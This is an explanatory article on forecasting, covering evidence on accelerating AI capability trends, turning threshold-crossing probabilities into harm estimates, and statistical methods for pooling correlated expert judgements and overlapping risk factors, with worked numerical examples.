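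A second break may have come in October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's capabilities have improved about twice as fast since that October as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes Anthropic's own version of the ECI and three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the slope.

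The two readings lead to different forecasts because a step happens once, while a steeper slope adds more every month. METR's new slope is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old one, so the old one was about 15. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Over the next year, METR's slope would add about 29 points, dprkay's about 25, and a step alone about 15. By Naam's rule, the 14-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is nearly three doublings of the time horizon.

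Whether the speed-up will last depends partly on what caused it. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from AI helping with the research, and METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

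OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for Epoch AI's version since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A forecaster should therefore give some probability to a second break in AI progress as a whole, but shouldn't simply replace the old slope with Anthropic's.

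### From capability to harm

Getting from the probability that some model crosses a threshold to the probability that someone gets hurt requires a further judgement about what the capability does outside the test. Time horizons are easy to misread when making that judgement. They describe the difficulty of self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, measured by how long the tasks take people who are new to the project, so a 53-hour horizon would not mean that a model can work alone for 53 hours. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original time horizon paper's main authors thinks that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

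Estimated time horizons are much shorter for real work. Naam estimates that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizons through the ECI gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap was predictable, since an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed.

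Real performance is improving, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, nearly tripling the odds of success. Staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the rise may not reflect better performance alone. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that called for more judgement, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

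Suppose an expert nevertheless puts the chance of some specific harm at 4% if the threshold is crossed and 1% if it is not (both figures are invented). With the 45% from the worked example, the probability of harm is

$$0.45 \times 4\% + 0.55 \times 1\% = 2.35\%$$

Raising the crossing probability from 35% to 55%, its whole range, changes the answer only from 2.05% to 2.65%. If the expert had said 10% instead of 4%, the answer would be 5.05%. In this example, the judgement about consequences affects the answer more than the trend estimate does, which is why some models of AI-assisted cyberattacks separately estimate how benchmark scores translate into successful attacks.

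The expert's 4% must be the probability of harm if the threshold is crossed. An expert who gives an overall probability of harm has already allowed for the chance that the threshold won't be crossed, so multiplying that answer by 45% would count that chance twice.

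## Pooling experts who have seen the same evidence

The 4% chance of harm in that example came from a single expert. Forecasters usually ask several, because different people know different things and their errors partly cancel. The right rule for pooling the experts' estimates depends largely on how much of their evidence is the same.

### Collecting the judgements

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again, often for several rounds. The experts don't meet, so a senior colleague can't pressure the others and nobody loses face by changing an answer.

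*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert researches the question, then anonymously gives a best estimate of the probability, a lower and an upper bound, and reasons. The experts then see all the estimates on a plot, along with the reasons for them, discuss their differences, and look for reasons why the event might or might not happen. Each expert then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

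Two experts who agree in the first round, before any discussion, may have reached the same view from separate evidence. By the second round they have heard each other's arguments, so their estimates will often be closer together. An analyst who treats the smaller spread as further confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

### Rules for pooling

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds the $n$ probabilities and divides by $n$. Experts at 2% and 20% pool to 11%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds:

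$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here the odds are 1/49 and 1/4. Their product is 1/196, and its square root is 1/14, or a probability of 6.7%. Taking the square root of the product gives the same result as averaging the log-odds. A third option is the median, which is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of answers is even.

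| Experts' probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 20% | 11% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 2%, 5%, 20% | 9% | 6.1% | 5% |
| 0.02%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2%, 5%, 80% | 29% | 14% | 5% |

The arithmetic mean is almost the same whether one expert answers 2% or 0.02%, although the second is a far stronger claim. The geometric mean gives that claim its full weight, which is a problem if the expert was careless with small numbers, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero. The median gives outlying answers little influence, even when the experts who gave them are the only ones with relevant knowledge.

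The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts has the right model and nobody knows which, since it is then a mixture of their views. But its result depends on whether the analyst averages the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 2% and 20%, and both then receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they update first and the analyst then averages, the result is 24%. If the analyst averages first and then updates the 11%, the result is 27%. The geometric mean of odds gives 18% in either order.

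The geometric mean of odds has its own inconsistency. Suppose one expert gives 2% to a short delay and 20% to a long one, and another expert reverses the figures. Both put the chance of some delay at 22%, so pooling their totals gives 22%. Pooling each kind of delay separately gives 6.7% for each, for a total of only 13%. The arithmetic mean gives 22% either way. McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on an optimal pooling rule.

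### Weighting experts by their record

An arithmetic mean can also be weighted. In the classical model, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, the weights come from a test. Experts give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their distribution for a set of calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Each expert's weight is then

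$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \ \text{ if } C_i \ge \alpha, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Statistical accuracy, $C_i$, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much as expert $i$ did. Informativeness, $I_i$, is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. The minimum statistical accuracy is $\alpha$.

Suppose two surveyors each answer ten calibration questions, and the true value falls outside the first surveyor's 90% range twice and the second's four times. If the misses split evenly between too high and too low, and the other true values split evenly above and below the surveyors' medians, their accuracy scores are about 0.83 and 0.10. If their ranges are equally informative, the first surveyor gets 89% of the weight and the second gets 11%. A difference of two misses can therefore take most of the weight away from an expert.

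Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weights on 49 professional studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They computed the weights from 80% of the questions in each study and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about two in ten million. The gain came from narrower distributions, since the average accuracy score was a little lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

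The paper also reports that performance weighting brings single-number predictions 65% closer to the truth, meaning that the plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times as large. Much of this gain comes from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of only their medians. The plain average's error was also 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted combination of the distributions, so the performance weights account for a further factor of only about 1.13.

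Combining experts' full distributions can give a much more accurate estimate than averaging their medians. A panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Cooke tested his own method here. According to Cooke and colleagues, Wilson and Farrow also found that equal weights did worse, but worried that experts who performed well might not keep doing so. Cooke and colleagues responded by randomly reassigning the answers among the members of each panel. In the real panels, the best experts performed better, and experts differed more from one another, than this shuffling could plausibly produce. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test can't show that an expert who does well on today's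 questions will also do well on ones that resolve in twenty years.

Hanea and colleagues point out that the evidence for performance weights comes from measurable quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples, and that scoring experts reliably on event probabilities takes many more calibration questions. They tried weighting experts by other measures instead, including how well they reasoned and how willing they were to change their minds. Most of the resulting pools beat the simple average and the median, but most performed about as well as one another.

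### One prior and several experts

With weights between zero and one, none of these rules can produce an answer outside the range of the experts' own answers, even when the evidence justifies one. Suppose three experts all know that 10% of similar projects fail. Each examines the same project and estimates a 30% chance that it will fail. Every rule above gives a pooled estimate of 30%.

That is correct if all three read the same document and learned the same thing from it. But suppose each found something different, and the findings are conditionally independent. The prior odds are 1/9 and each expert's odds are 3/7, so each finding multiplied the odds by (3/7)/(1/9) = 3.86. As with the two tests for a genetic trait, the analyst should count the prior only once:

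$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3.86^3 = 6.38$$

This is a probability of 86%. Simply multiplying the experts' odds would give 7%.

The same correction works for shared evidence other than the prior. If all three experts also read the same report, the analyst multiplies by the report's likelihood ratio once and divides it out of each expert's own finding.

| What the experts share | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
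| Only the 10% prior | 86% |
| The prior and a report with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 61% |
| The prior and a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 41% |
| All their evidence | 30% |

The answers in this table differ by a factor of nearly three, although every expert says 30% in every row. An analyst who has only the three numbers can't tell which row applies, so in a good elicitation the analyst also asks the experts what they relied on. If the experts tell each other what they found, as the IDEA protocol encourages, each of them can update to 86% and a plain average will be correct.

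Extremizing is the usual shortcut. The analyst pushes the pooled estimate further from the middle to make up for evidence that the experts did not share. On the log-odds scale, with $L_0$ for the prior and $\bar{L}$ for the experts' average, it can be written as

$$L = L_0 + a(\bar{L} - L_0)$$

The factor $a$ is 1 if the experts' evidence is identical and 3 if three experts have entirely separate evidence. A factor of 2 would give 62% here.

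Analysts often extremize away from 50% instead of the base rate, by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. The two methods are equivalent when the base rate is 50%. In this example, extremizing away from 50% moves the pooled estimate in the wrong direction, because the experts' estimates are above the base rate but below 50%. Squaring their pooled odds lowers the estimate from 30% to 16%, although all three experts found evidence that the project is riskier than usual.

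Extremizing is justified when experts are individually well calibrated, hold partly separate evidence, and started from a known prior. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging calibrated distributions produces a distribution that is too spread out, and they list several transformations that correct this. If the experts are overconfident, though, extremizing makes the error worse. In the example above, if each expert should have said 20% instead of 30%, each one's findings had a ratio of 2.25, and the combined probability should be 56% rather than 86%.

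### How many experts a panel is worth

When experts estimate a quantity, such as the length of a delay, the cost of sharing evidence has a simple formula. Suppose each of $n$ experts makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

An average of $m$ independent experts would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

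$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived how many independent experts are equivalent to a group whose errors are correlated, and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much precision as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts.

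| Error correlation | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is $1/\rho$, so after the first few experts, adding a different kind of expert is usually better than adding another of the same kind.

The same calculation applies when a forecaster asks ten language models for estimates, for example as simulated experts in a model of cyberattacks. Developers train these models on much of the same public text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, ten models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

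Published correlations between human experts are high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite ranges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60.

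These figures cannot go straight into the formula, however. They are correlations between judgements, and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters would agree closely because both would be close to the truth. A formula by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu also give, does use correlations between judgements:

$$r_{\text{panel}} = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

Here $r$ is the average correlation between an expert's judgements and the truth, and $c$ is the average correlation between experts. If two experts have $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, their pooled judgement has a correlation of 0.62 with the truth, barely more than one of them alone. If we replace one with a weaker expert, whose judgements have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth but 0.3 with the remaining expert's, the average $r$ falls to 0.55, but the pooled judgement's correlation with the truth rises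 to 0.68.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the correlation between experts comes from. In their model, each expert forms a weighted average of some cues and adds random noise. They found that the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. Suppose the site manager judges a project only by its groundworks and the architect only by the steel deliveries. If those two cues have a correlation of 0.6, so will the judgements, even though the experts have looked at different things. Noise lowers the correlation, to 0.3 if it makes up half the variance in each person's judgements. A low correlation between experts may therefore mean that they have separate evidence or only that they are inconsistent.

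An analyst who has no past forecasts from which to measure the correlation can ask people to estimate it directly. In experiments reported in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), such direct estimates varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of question. Averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates further.

### When the weaker forecast gets a negative weight

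The effective number assumes equally good experts. For two forecasts of different quality, Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 which weights minimize the variance of the combined error. Call the error sizes (standard deviations) $\sigma_1$ for the better forecast and $\sigma_2$ for the weaker one. The weaker forecast should get

$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

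and the better one should get the rest. With error sizes of 1 and 2, this is $(1-2\rho)/(5-4\rho)$.

| Error correlation | Weight on the weaker forecast | Error size with these weights | Error size of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.89 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the weaker forecast gets no weight, and above that its weight is negative. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the better forecaster expects a delay of 10 weeks and the weaker one expects 14. The combined forecast is 4/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 14, or 8.7 weeks, which is lower than either. The two forecasters tend to err in the same direction, and the weaker one tends to err further, so if the weaker forecast is higher, both are probably too high.

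This weighting works only if the analyst knows the correlation. If the analyst assumes 0.8 but the correlation is really 0.5, the combined forecast has an error size of 1.15, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. The formula is most fragile when the two forecasts are similar. With error sizes of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.95, the weights are 137.5% and −37.5%, and an analyst who misjudges which forecast is better will give the negative weight to the better one.

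Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, studied the usual remedy of setting negative weights to zero. They found that this often helps by making the estimated weights more stable, but that zero is an arbitrary limit. When they chose the limit from the data instead, their combined forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Such gains are hard to get. As the economist Elliott notes, Bates and Granger had already seen how well simple averages perform, and errors in estimated weights are one reason equal weights often win in practice.

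### Correcting for overlap that nobody has recorded

All these corrections need a number for the overlap, which analysts seldom have. Palley and Soll's pivoting method gets this information from the experts by asking each for their own estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate.

Suppose six surveyors estimate the delay to a building. All have read a report that suggests 4 weeks, and each has also made their own inspection, which is as reliable as the report. The inspections suggest 10 weeks on average. Each surveyor gives the report and their inspection equal weight, so their estimates average 7 weeks. But all seven sources should have equal weight, which gives (4 + 6 × 10)/7 = 9.1 weeks. The surveyors' average is too low because the report has half the weight instead of a seventh.

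A surveyor whose best guess is 7 weeks will also expect the other inspections to point to about 7 weeks. The others will have combined their inspections with the report's 4 weeks, so the surveyor should predict that their estimates average 5.5. Such predictions are 1.5 weeks closer to the shared report than the average estimate of 7 weeks, and this gap shows the direction in which the report has shifted that average. The simplest form of pivoting adds the gap to the average estimate and gets 8.5 weeks. The analyst doesn't need to know about the report, but the surveyors must know that their colleagues have read it. If each thinks that nobody else has, they will all predict about 7 weeks and the correction will disappear.

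*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) estimates the overlap in forecasters' information from the forecasts themselves. It assumes that calibrated forecasters disagree because each has used a different part of the available information. Many other pooling methods treat disagreement as noise around the truth, which would be a good reason to average. Under the framework's assumption, the variance of a person's forecasts measures how much information that person uses, and the covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much information they share.

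If the quantities follow normal distributions, the best combined forecast follows from these variances and covariances. For $n$ equally informed forecasters, with a correlation of $c$ between the forecasts of any two, the analyst should take the average's distance from the prior and multiply it by

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

This is the effective-number formula again, but here it gives the extremizing factor and uses the correlation between forecasts instead of between errors. Suppose a typical project is 4 weeks late and two surveyors both expect this one to be 7 weeks late. The combined forecast is 7 weeks if their information is identical, 8 if they share half of it, and 10 if they share none.

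Satopää and colleagues tested their approach on probabilities from the Good Judgment Project, a large project forecasting political events, and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases it beat standard methods that treat disagreement as noise. The students all had the same photographs but could use different parts of that evidence, so experts who have read the same documents don't necessarily share all their information. The framework assumes calibrated forecasts, and an analyst with one question and five experts has little data to estimate the covariances.

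Double-counting also shrinks when experts neglect the base rate. In an example from *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024), a disease affects 15% of people and a test for it is 80% accurate. Most people would say that someone who tests positive has an 80% chance of having the disease, but the correct figure is 41%. Kong and colleagues measure this neglect with a number $\lambda$. An expert's odds are the likelihood ratio of the evidence times the prior odds raised to the power $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives the correct odds and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the base rate.

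For two experts with conditionally independent evidence, the ideal value of $\lambda$ is one half. Each expert then includes half of the prior on the log-odds scale, so multiplying their odds counts it exactly once, and the analyst doesn't need to know it. Take two of the experts from the earlier example, who said 30% after starting from 10%. With $\lambda$ at one half, each would say 56%, which is too high for one finding alone. Multiplying their odds gives 1.29 × 1.29 = 1.65, or 62%, which is correct for the two findings together.

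Kong and colleagues measured worst-case regret, which is the most by which a pooling rule's expected squared error can exceed that of someone who knows exactly how the experts' evidence relates to the event. If both experts are perfectly Bayesian, no rule that uses only their two probabilities can guarantee a regret below 0.0225. When $\lambda$ is one half, some rule reduces the worst-case regret almost to zero.

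In the empirical part of the paper, participants ranged from ignoring the base rate to reporting only the base rate. Across the whole sample, a simple average beat the rules designed to balance the base rate, though some of those rules beat the average among participants who neglected it. An analyst would need to know how a group of experts treats base rates before relying on these rules.

### How people combine dependent advice

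Many users of forecasts combine the advice in their heads, without a formula. Enke and Zimmermann's participants often missed an overlap when they had to work it out from a description of who had seen what. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people do better when the overlap is obvious.

Their participants estimated a team's chances in imaginary tennis doubles matches. Players were paired at random, so one player's skill gave no information about the other's. Two scouts gave forecasts. In one condition both scouts had watched both players, and in the other each had watched a different player. Participants rated the team's chances on a nine-point scale from "terrible" to "excellent" after hearing the first scout, and again after hearing the second. In the first study, with 241 people, the scouts' forecasts were identical, for example 70% and 70%.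 In the second, with 238 people, they differed by one step, for example 70% and 80%.

| Average move towards the nearer end of the scale, in points | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Second study | 0.22 | 0.36 |

People changed their ratings more when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should, but the difference was only about a seventh of a point. In the first study, they left their rating unchanged on 57% of trials. Changing a rating slightly after hearing the same evidence twice is not necessarily a mistake, since a second scout can confirm that the first didn't misread it.

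The effect was also less consistent for forecasts below 50%, where most forecasts of serious harm lie. In the first study, separate evidence made people more likely to lower an already low rating, but the difference in how far they moved their ratings was not statistically significant.

Whether the advice came in words or numbers mattered more than whether it was independent. In the first study, hearing a phrase such as "rather likely" from both scouts moved people by 0.45 points on average, while hearing the matching percentage from both moved them by 0.15.

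## Risk factors that carry the same information

Items on a risk checklist can reflect the same evidence, as surveyors' judgements do when they have all read the same report. Suppose the client now worries that the contractor will abandon the job, which happens on 10% of similar projects. Subcontractors are complaining of late payment, and fewer workers are turning up than planned. Each of these warning signs appears on 60% of abandoned projects and 20% of completed ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. (All these figures are invented.) The prior odds are 1/9, and multiplying by 3 twice gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

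That answer assumes the two signs are conditionally independent, in which case both would appear on 36% of abandoned projects and 4% of completed ones. If the records instead show 50% and 12%, the joint likelihood ratio is 50/12 = 4.2, which gives odds of 0.46 and a probability of 32%. If one sign only repeated the information in the other, the joint ratio would be 3 and the probability 25%.

The table shows the 50% and 12% case for 1,000 projects.

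| Signs present | Abandoned | Completed | Actual probability of abandonment | Probability from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 108 | 32% | 50% |
| Only one | 20 | 144 | 12% | 14% |
| Neither | 30 | 648 | 4.4% | 2.7% |

A missing sign is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 40/80 = 0.5, and a forecaster can double-count it just as easily. Multiplying the two signs' likelihood ratios therefore makes the client too worried when both signs are present and too relaxed when both are absent.

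### Five ways two factors can be related

Kraemer and colleagues (2001), in *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?*, classify pairs of risk factors by whether one comes before the other, whether the two are correlated, and whether one dominates. To test for dominance, they compare four rules for giving a warning: when the first factor is present, when the second is, when at least one is, and when both are. A factor dominates if the rule that uses it alone predicts best, and the two factors codominate if one of the combined rules does.

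Cohen's kappa can score the rules by how well their warnings match outcomes beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. In the contractor example, kappa is 0.25 for either sign alone, 0.21 for a warning when at least one appears, and 0.30 for a warning only when both do. The signs codominate and have a correlation of 0.55, so they are overlapping risk factors if neither regularly comes first.

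| Relationship | Tests | Medical example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Correlated; the proxy does not come first; the other factor dominates | Ball-throwing ability at age 10, a proxy for sex in predicting teenage depression | Drop the proxy |
| Overlapping | Correlated; neither comes first; they codominate | High scores on two depression scales, in predicting a suicide attempt | Merge them |
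| Independent | Uncorrelated; neither comes first; they codominate | Sex and ethnicity, in predicting obesity | Keep both |
| Mediator | Correlated; the mediator comes second; it dominates or they codominate | HIV infection, between unprotected sex and AIDS | Keep both as links in a possible causal chain |
| Moderator | Uncorrelated; the moderator comes first; they codominate | Sex, which seems to change how much early puberty matters for panic disorder | Split the cases by the moderator |

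Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, gives the ball-throwing example and remarks that teaching young girls to throw better probably won't prevent depression. A proxy can still help a forecaster who has no data on the factor behind it. If the client can't find out whether subcontractors are being paid, a rumour about it is still some evidence.

Mediators also need different treatment in forecasting than in prevention. A doctor who knows that a patient has HIV learns little more about the risk of AIDS from the patient's sexual history. But someone planning a prevention campaign needs to know both that sex can transmit HIV and that HIV can cause AIDS, because breaking either link would prevent some cases.

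Kraemer's correlation test can mislead forecasters because it counts factors as independent only if they are uncorrelated across the whole population. Conditionally independent signs, such as the late groundworks and the architect's own inspection, are usually correlated across the population, so they would fail the test even though multiplying their likelihood ratios is exactly right. The classification helps forecasters choose which factors to use, but they still need a joint likelihood ratio, or a substitute for one, to know how much to discount those factors.

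### Correcting for the overlap

The most direct remedy is a joint frequency table like the one for the contractor. It requires records that list every sign for every case, and enough cases for each combination of signs. With only 100 projects on file, about ten would be abandoned, and five of those would show both signs. One more or one fewer such project would change the client's answer from 32% to 36% or 27%. Ten signs would have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would probably never have occurred.

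Regression can get by with less data because it assumes a simpler pattern. Logistic regression, the usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, fits the equation

$$\text{log-odds} = b_0 + b_1A + b_2B + b_3AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 if a sign is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient $b_1$ is the effect of the first sign when the second is absent, and $b_3$ is any extra effect of having both. For the contractor, $b_0$ is −3.07, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 1.10, and $b_3$ is 0.11. Adding all four gives −0.76, which converts back to 32%.

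If we ignore whether workers are missing, the odds of abandonment are six times as high for projects with late payments as for those without (3 divided by 0.5). Among projects with a full workforce, they are only three times as high, since $e^{1.10}$ is about 3. The rest of the difference came from worker shortages, which tend to accompany late payments. With many signs, analysts usually leave out most of the interaction terms. Leaving out all of them reduces the number of coefficients needed for ten signs from 1,024 to eleven.

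Such adjustments can be large and unstable. *Cancer Risk and Behavioral Factors, Comorbidities, and Functional Status* tested pairs of risk factors in elderly Americans and found that smoking changed the apparent effects of many other factors on lung cancer. Adding smoking to the model moved the estimated effect of sex by 2.2 standard errors in the 1994 data but only 0.6 in the 1999 data.

Kraemer argues that adjusting for a factor changes the question, and she objects to the common claim that it removes the factor's effect. She gives a formula that splits the raw difference in risk between people with and without a factor into three parts. In the contractor example, 25% of projects with late payments end in abandonment, compared with 5.3% of those without, a difference of 19.7 points. By her formula, 13.6 points are the average effect of late payments with the workforce held fixed, 7.5 come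 from the correlated shortage of workers, and the interaction between the two subtracts 1.4. A client who knows about the payments but not about the workforce should estimate the risk of abandonment at 25%, because that figure includes the chance that workers are missing as well.

When two factors measure the same thing, merging them into one score is often simpler. Kraemer suggests combining a baby's birth weight and gestational age into a measure of maturity at birth. Merging can also reduce measurement error, depending on how it is done. Kraemer and colleagues considered a hypothetical population in which two imperfect tests measured one underlying condition. Alone, the tests had kappas of 0.82 and 0.75. A warning when either test was positive had a kappa of 0.89, but requiring both to be positive reduced it to 0.70. An analyst can build a merged score without outcome data, as Epoch AI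 does with correlated benchmarks, but the score loses information found in only one of its parts.

The last remedy is to model the common cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables' probabilities depend on which others. Suppose a cash shortage causes both of the contractor's signs. The analyst adds a node for the shortage, with an arrow to each sign. If the contractor is short of cash on 66% of abandoned projects and 15% of completed ones, and each sign appears on 87% of projects with a shortage and 8% of those without, the network reproduces all the percentages in the original example to within rounding.

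In this network, further signs of the same shortage would add little. The two signs together already give a probability of 32%. Knowing for certain, from the contractor's accounts, that it was short of cash would give a likelihood ratio of only 66/15 = 4.4 and a probability of 33%. But a forecaster who multiplied in the likelihood ratio of a third such sign would reach 75%.

However, few clients have the records of contractors' finances needed to estimate these probabilities. Experts can estimate them instead, but the correction then depends on whether the experts' diagram is right. If missing workers also cause delays that lead the contractor to give up, the diagram needs another arrow, and the 33% limit no longer holds.

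### When the joint effect exceeds the product

Two factors can also be stronger together than their separate likelihood ratios suggest. In a hypothetical example from Kraemer and colleagues, 20% of people have a certain genotype and 10% live in a toxic environment, independently of genotype. People with both have a 99% chance of a disorder, and everyone else has a 5% chance.

A researcher who studied only the genotype would find a risk of 14.4% among those who have it, and one who studied only the environment would find a risk of 23.8% among those exposed. The overall rate is 6.9%, so the likelihood ratios are about 2.3 and 4.2. Multiplying them gives a 42% chance of the disorder for a person with both factors, when the correct figure is 99%. For someone with the genotype who lives in a safe environment, multiplying gives 11%, when the correct figure is 5%. A regression with only separate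 terms for the two factors would not capture this pattern either, so the analyst has to include the interaction or study the two genotypes separately.

Real interactions are usually smaller. Smoking and drinking both increase the risk of head and neck cancer. The nationwide cohort study *Smoking, Alcohol, and Their Interaction* found that people who had smoked and who drank moderately or heavily had 2.42 times the hazard (the rate of new cases) of people who did neither. This was 1.25 times the product of the separate effects, which was about 1.94.

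*Revisit of an unanswered question by pooled analysis of eight cohort studies* combined data on oesophageal cancer in 162,826 Japanese men. The hazard ratios were 2.92 for smoking alone, 2.73 for drinking alone and 8.86 for both. The joint ratio was not significantly different from 7.97, the product of the first two. If the extra risks added instead, the joint ratio would be 4.65. Whether smoking and drinking interact therefore depends on whether the researcher expects risks to add or to multiply. A forecaster who multiplies the ratios already allows for a joint effect larger than the sum, and needs a further correction only if the joint effect differs from the product.

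The joint effect of two risk factors may also be smaller than the product of their separate effects. In the French West Indies, *Joint effect of tobacco, alcohol, and oral HPV infection* estimated odds ratios for head and neck cancer of 4.74 for infection with high-risk human papillomavirus alone and 6.30 for smoking alone. Their product is about 30, but the estimate for people with both was about 9. The confidence interval for the ratio of the joint estimate to the product ran from 0.07 to 1.24, which includes 1, so the two effects may simply multiply. Detecting an interaction requires many cases with both factors, which forecasters of rare events seldom have.

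### Dividing the cases among the causes

The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. These fractions can add up to more than 100%, because one case may have needed several causes.

Suppose 100 projects finished late. Sixty of them had both storms and late permits, and would have finished on time with only one of the two. Another 15 were late because of storms alone, 10 because of late permits alone, and 15 for other reasons. Without storms, 75 of the projects would have finished on time, and without late permits, 70 would have, so the attributable fractions are 75% and 70%. These add up to 145%, but only 85 projects would have finished on time without either problem. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate about whether totals above 100% are acceptable. They are acceptable as long as nobody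 treats the fractions as shares of a whole.

A common formula for the joint fraction subtracts each factor's fraction from 1, multiplies the remainders, and subtracts the product from 1. Here it gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 92.5%, which is too high. *Population fraction of Parkinson’s disease attributable to preventable risk factors* used this formula for three risk factors in men after finding no evidence of interaction between them. The formula also requires the factors to be uncorrelated in the population, and a test for interaction cannot show that they are.

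An analyst can divide the 85 projects between the two causes by imagining that the causes are removed one after the other. The result depends on the order, because the cause removed first is credited with all 60 shared cases. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the results over every possible order.

| Projects saved | Storms | Late permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each removed on its own | 75 | 70 | 145 |
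| Storms removed first | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Permits removed first | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 40 | 85 |

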